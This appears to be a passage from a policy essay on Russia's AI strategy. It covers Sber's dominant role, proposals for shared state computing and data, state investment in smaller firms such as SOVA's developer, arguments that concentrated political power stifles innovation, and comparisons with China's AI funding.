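The Kuznetsov story is the best evidence, though indirect, of what Ovchinsky thinks the state should do. He regrets that the Soviet leadership stopped a system meant to run the economy and the military, which suggests he sees a large role for the state in technology. He does not say whether a modern government should own AI companies, fund them or only buy their products.

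In 2021 Stephanie Petrella, Chris Miller and Benjamin Cooper drew attention to how heavily Russia relied on state-owned firms to lead its AI planning, while Yandex, the country's most capable private internet company, was sidelined. Sber played a large part in drafting the 2019 strategy and also sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in rules and subsidies that suit its own products. Even if its managers are scrupulous, they know banking and their own customers best and may overlook ideas that a smaller company would try.

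Sber was a practical choice for a government that wanted a large domestic model quickly. Sber had money, data, engineers and millions of customers. Few other organisations could pay for such a model, and foreign investors were unlikely to fund a Russian competitor after 2022. These reasons support giving Sber money more strongly than they support letting it help write the plan.

In *Гонка за интеллектом* ("The Race for Intelligence"), Ekaterina Nabatnikova (2026), a media technologist and development director of the AIR Corporation, describes a more limited role for the state. She welcomes new powers for the digital ministry to coordinate AI adoption, because several ministries now share the job. The ministry would set common standards for cybersecurity, data access and compatibility with government systems. The state's main task would be to give businesses access to scarce computing power,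 open up anonymised government data and make sure different companies' systems can work together. The introduction to her interview warns that state support should not become a way to strengthen the largest players.

Her proposal would address much of the objection about Sber, since a small company could use the same data and computers as a big one. But it would only work if the ministry treated small and big companies equally, which is hard when computing power is scarce and the largest applicant is state-owned.

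The government has also invested directly in smaller companies. A state technology fund held up to 49% of Virtual Assistants, which develops SOVA, an open-source conversational AI system. In December 2026, CNews (2026) reported in *Государство вышло из амбициозного ИИ-проекта Касперской* ("The State Has Left Kasperskaya's Ambitious AI Project") that the founders had bought the fund out. The state had invested about a third of a billion rubles, or less than $4 million at the exchange rate TASS used for the 2024 amendments. Investment funds are supposed to sell their stakes eventually, so the sale isn't in itself a sign of failure. The small size of the investment is more revealing, because a single Chinese city provides several times as much in free computing.

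### What is left to companies

No known text by Ovchinsky explains what private companies would do under state leadership. The 2019 strategy at least allowed for competition between them.

Kiselev doubts that competition can survive in Russia. The social and economic problems Graham had in mind in 2016 were weak property rights, a lack of political competition and the absence of an independent legal system. Kiselev thinks little has changed since. Successful innovators threaten established elites, so where a small circle holds all the power, its members have the motive and the means to stop innovators. He concludes that such countries are bound to stagnate technologically.

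His example of Iran challenges the idea that sanctions can help domestic industry, because the gains there did not last. In the 2010s, sanctions kept foreign competitors out, and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly. Members of the elite then seized the businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up because they could not defend their property in court.

Russia has had similar but milder problems. The social network VK has state support and little competition, yet its shares lost more than 80% of their value in five years. The war hurt Russian shares in general, so poor management or state interference can't explain the whole fall. Yandex is a clearer case. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors for no more than half its market value, because the government required that discount from sellers based in "unfriendly" countries. The forced discount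 may discourage people from founding similar companies.

Kiselev also gives examples that count against his conclusion. The online marketplaces Avito, Wildberries and Ozon all grew into large businesses inside Russia despite the concentration of power there. However, selling goods online requires much less computing and foreign equipment than training a leading AI model.

### How far China's record carries over to Russia

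China is the best counterexample to Kiselev's claim that concentrated power always ends in stagnation. It has no political competition or independent courts, and it bars some of its leading AI entrepreneurs from going abroad, yet it is second only to the United States in AI. China's example doesn't rule out the narrower claim that concentrated power does damage unless something else makes up for it, and China has several advantages that Russia lacks.

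One obstacle to copying the Chinese programme is money. Chinese state funds invested $184 billion over 24 years, or about $7.7 billion a year. Russia's target for 2030 is AI services worth about $656 million a year, so the average annual Chinese state investment was nearly twelve times the sales Russia hopes for. Investment and sales are different things, but a gap that large makes it implausible that Russia could simply copy the programme.

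Pan was also counting on data and demand from more than a billion people. Russia has far fewer people, and its models have few foreign users. Selling abroad would help, but foreign customers can already get cheap or free models from China.

China also spreads its support more widely. The technology park in Wang's report houses hundreds of companies, and many of the best-known Chinese models come from private firms that compete fiercely. The Chinese state has chosen a direction and paid for much of the infrastructure, then let companies compete on products. Russia has far less of this competition because it relies on Sber. China's example is therefore a better argument for public funding than for planning by a state-owned firm.

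It is also hard to know how much state funding contributed to China's success. Private investors also put in large sums, and some of the state's $184 billion probably went to companies that would have grown anyway or that failed. American private investors spent $285 billion on AI in 2025 alone, more than the Chinese state funds spent in 24 years, and the Chinese government still considers its country behind.

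Free computing for small companies is probably the easiest Chinese measure for Russia to copy because it doesn't require a huge population or a new leading state-owned company, though the government would first have to obtain the chips.
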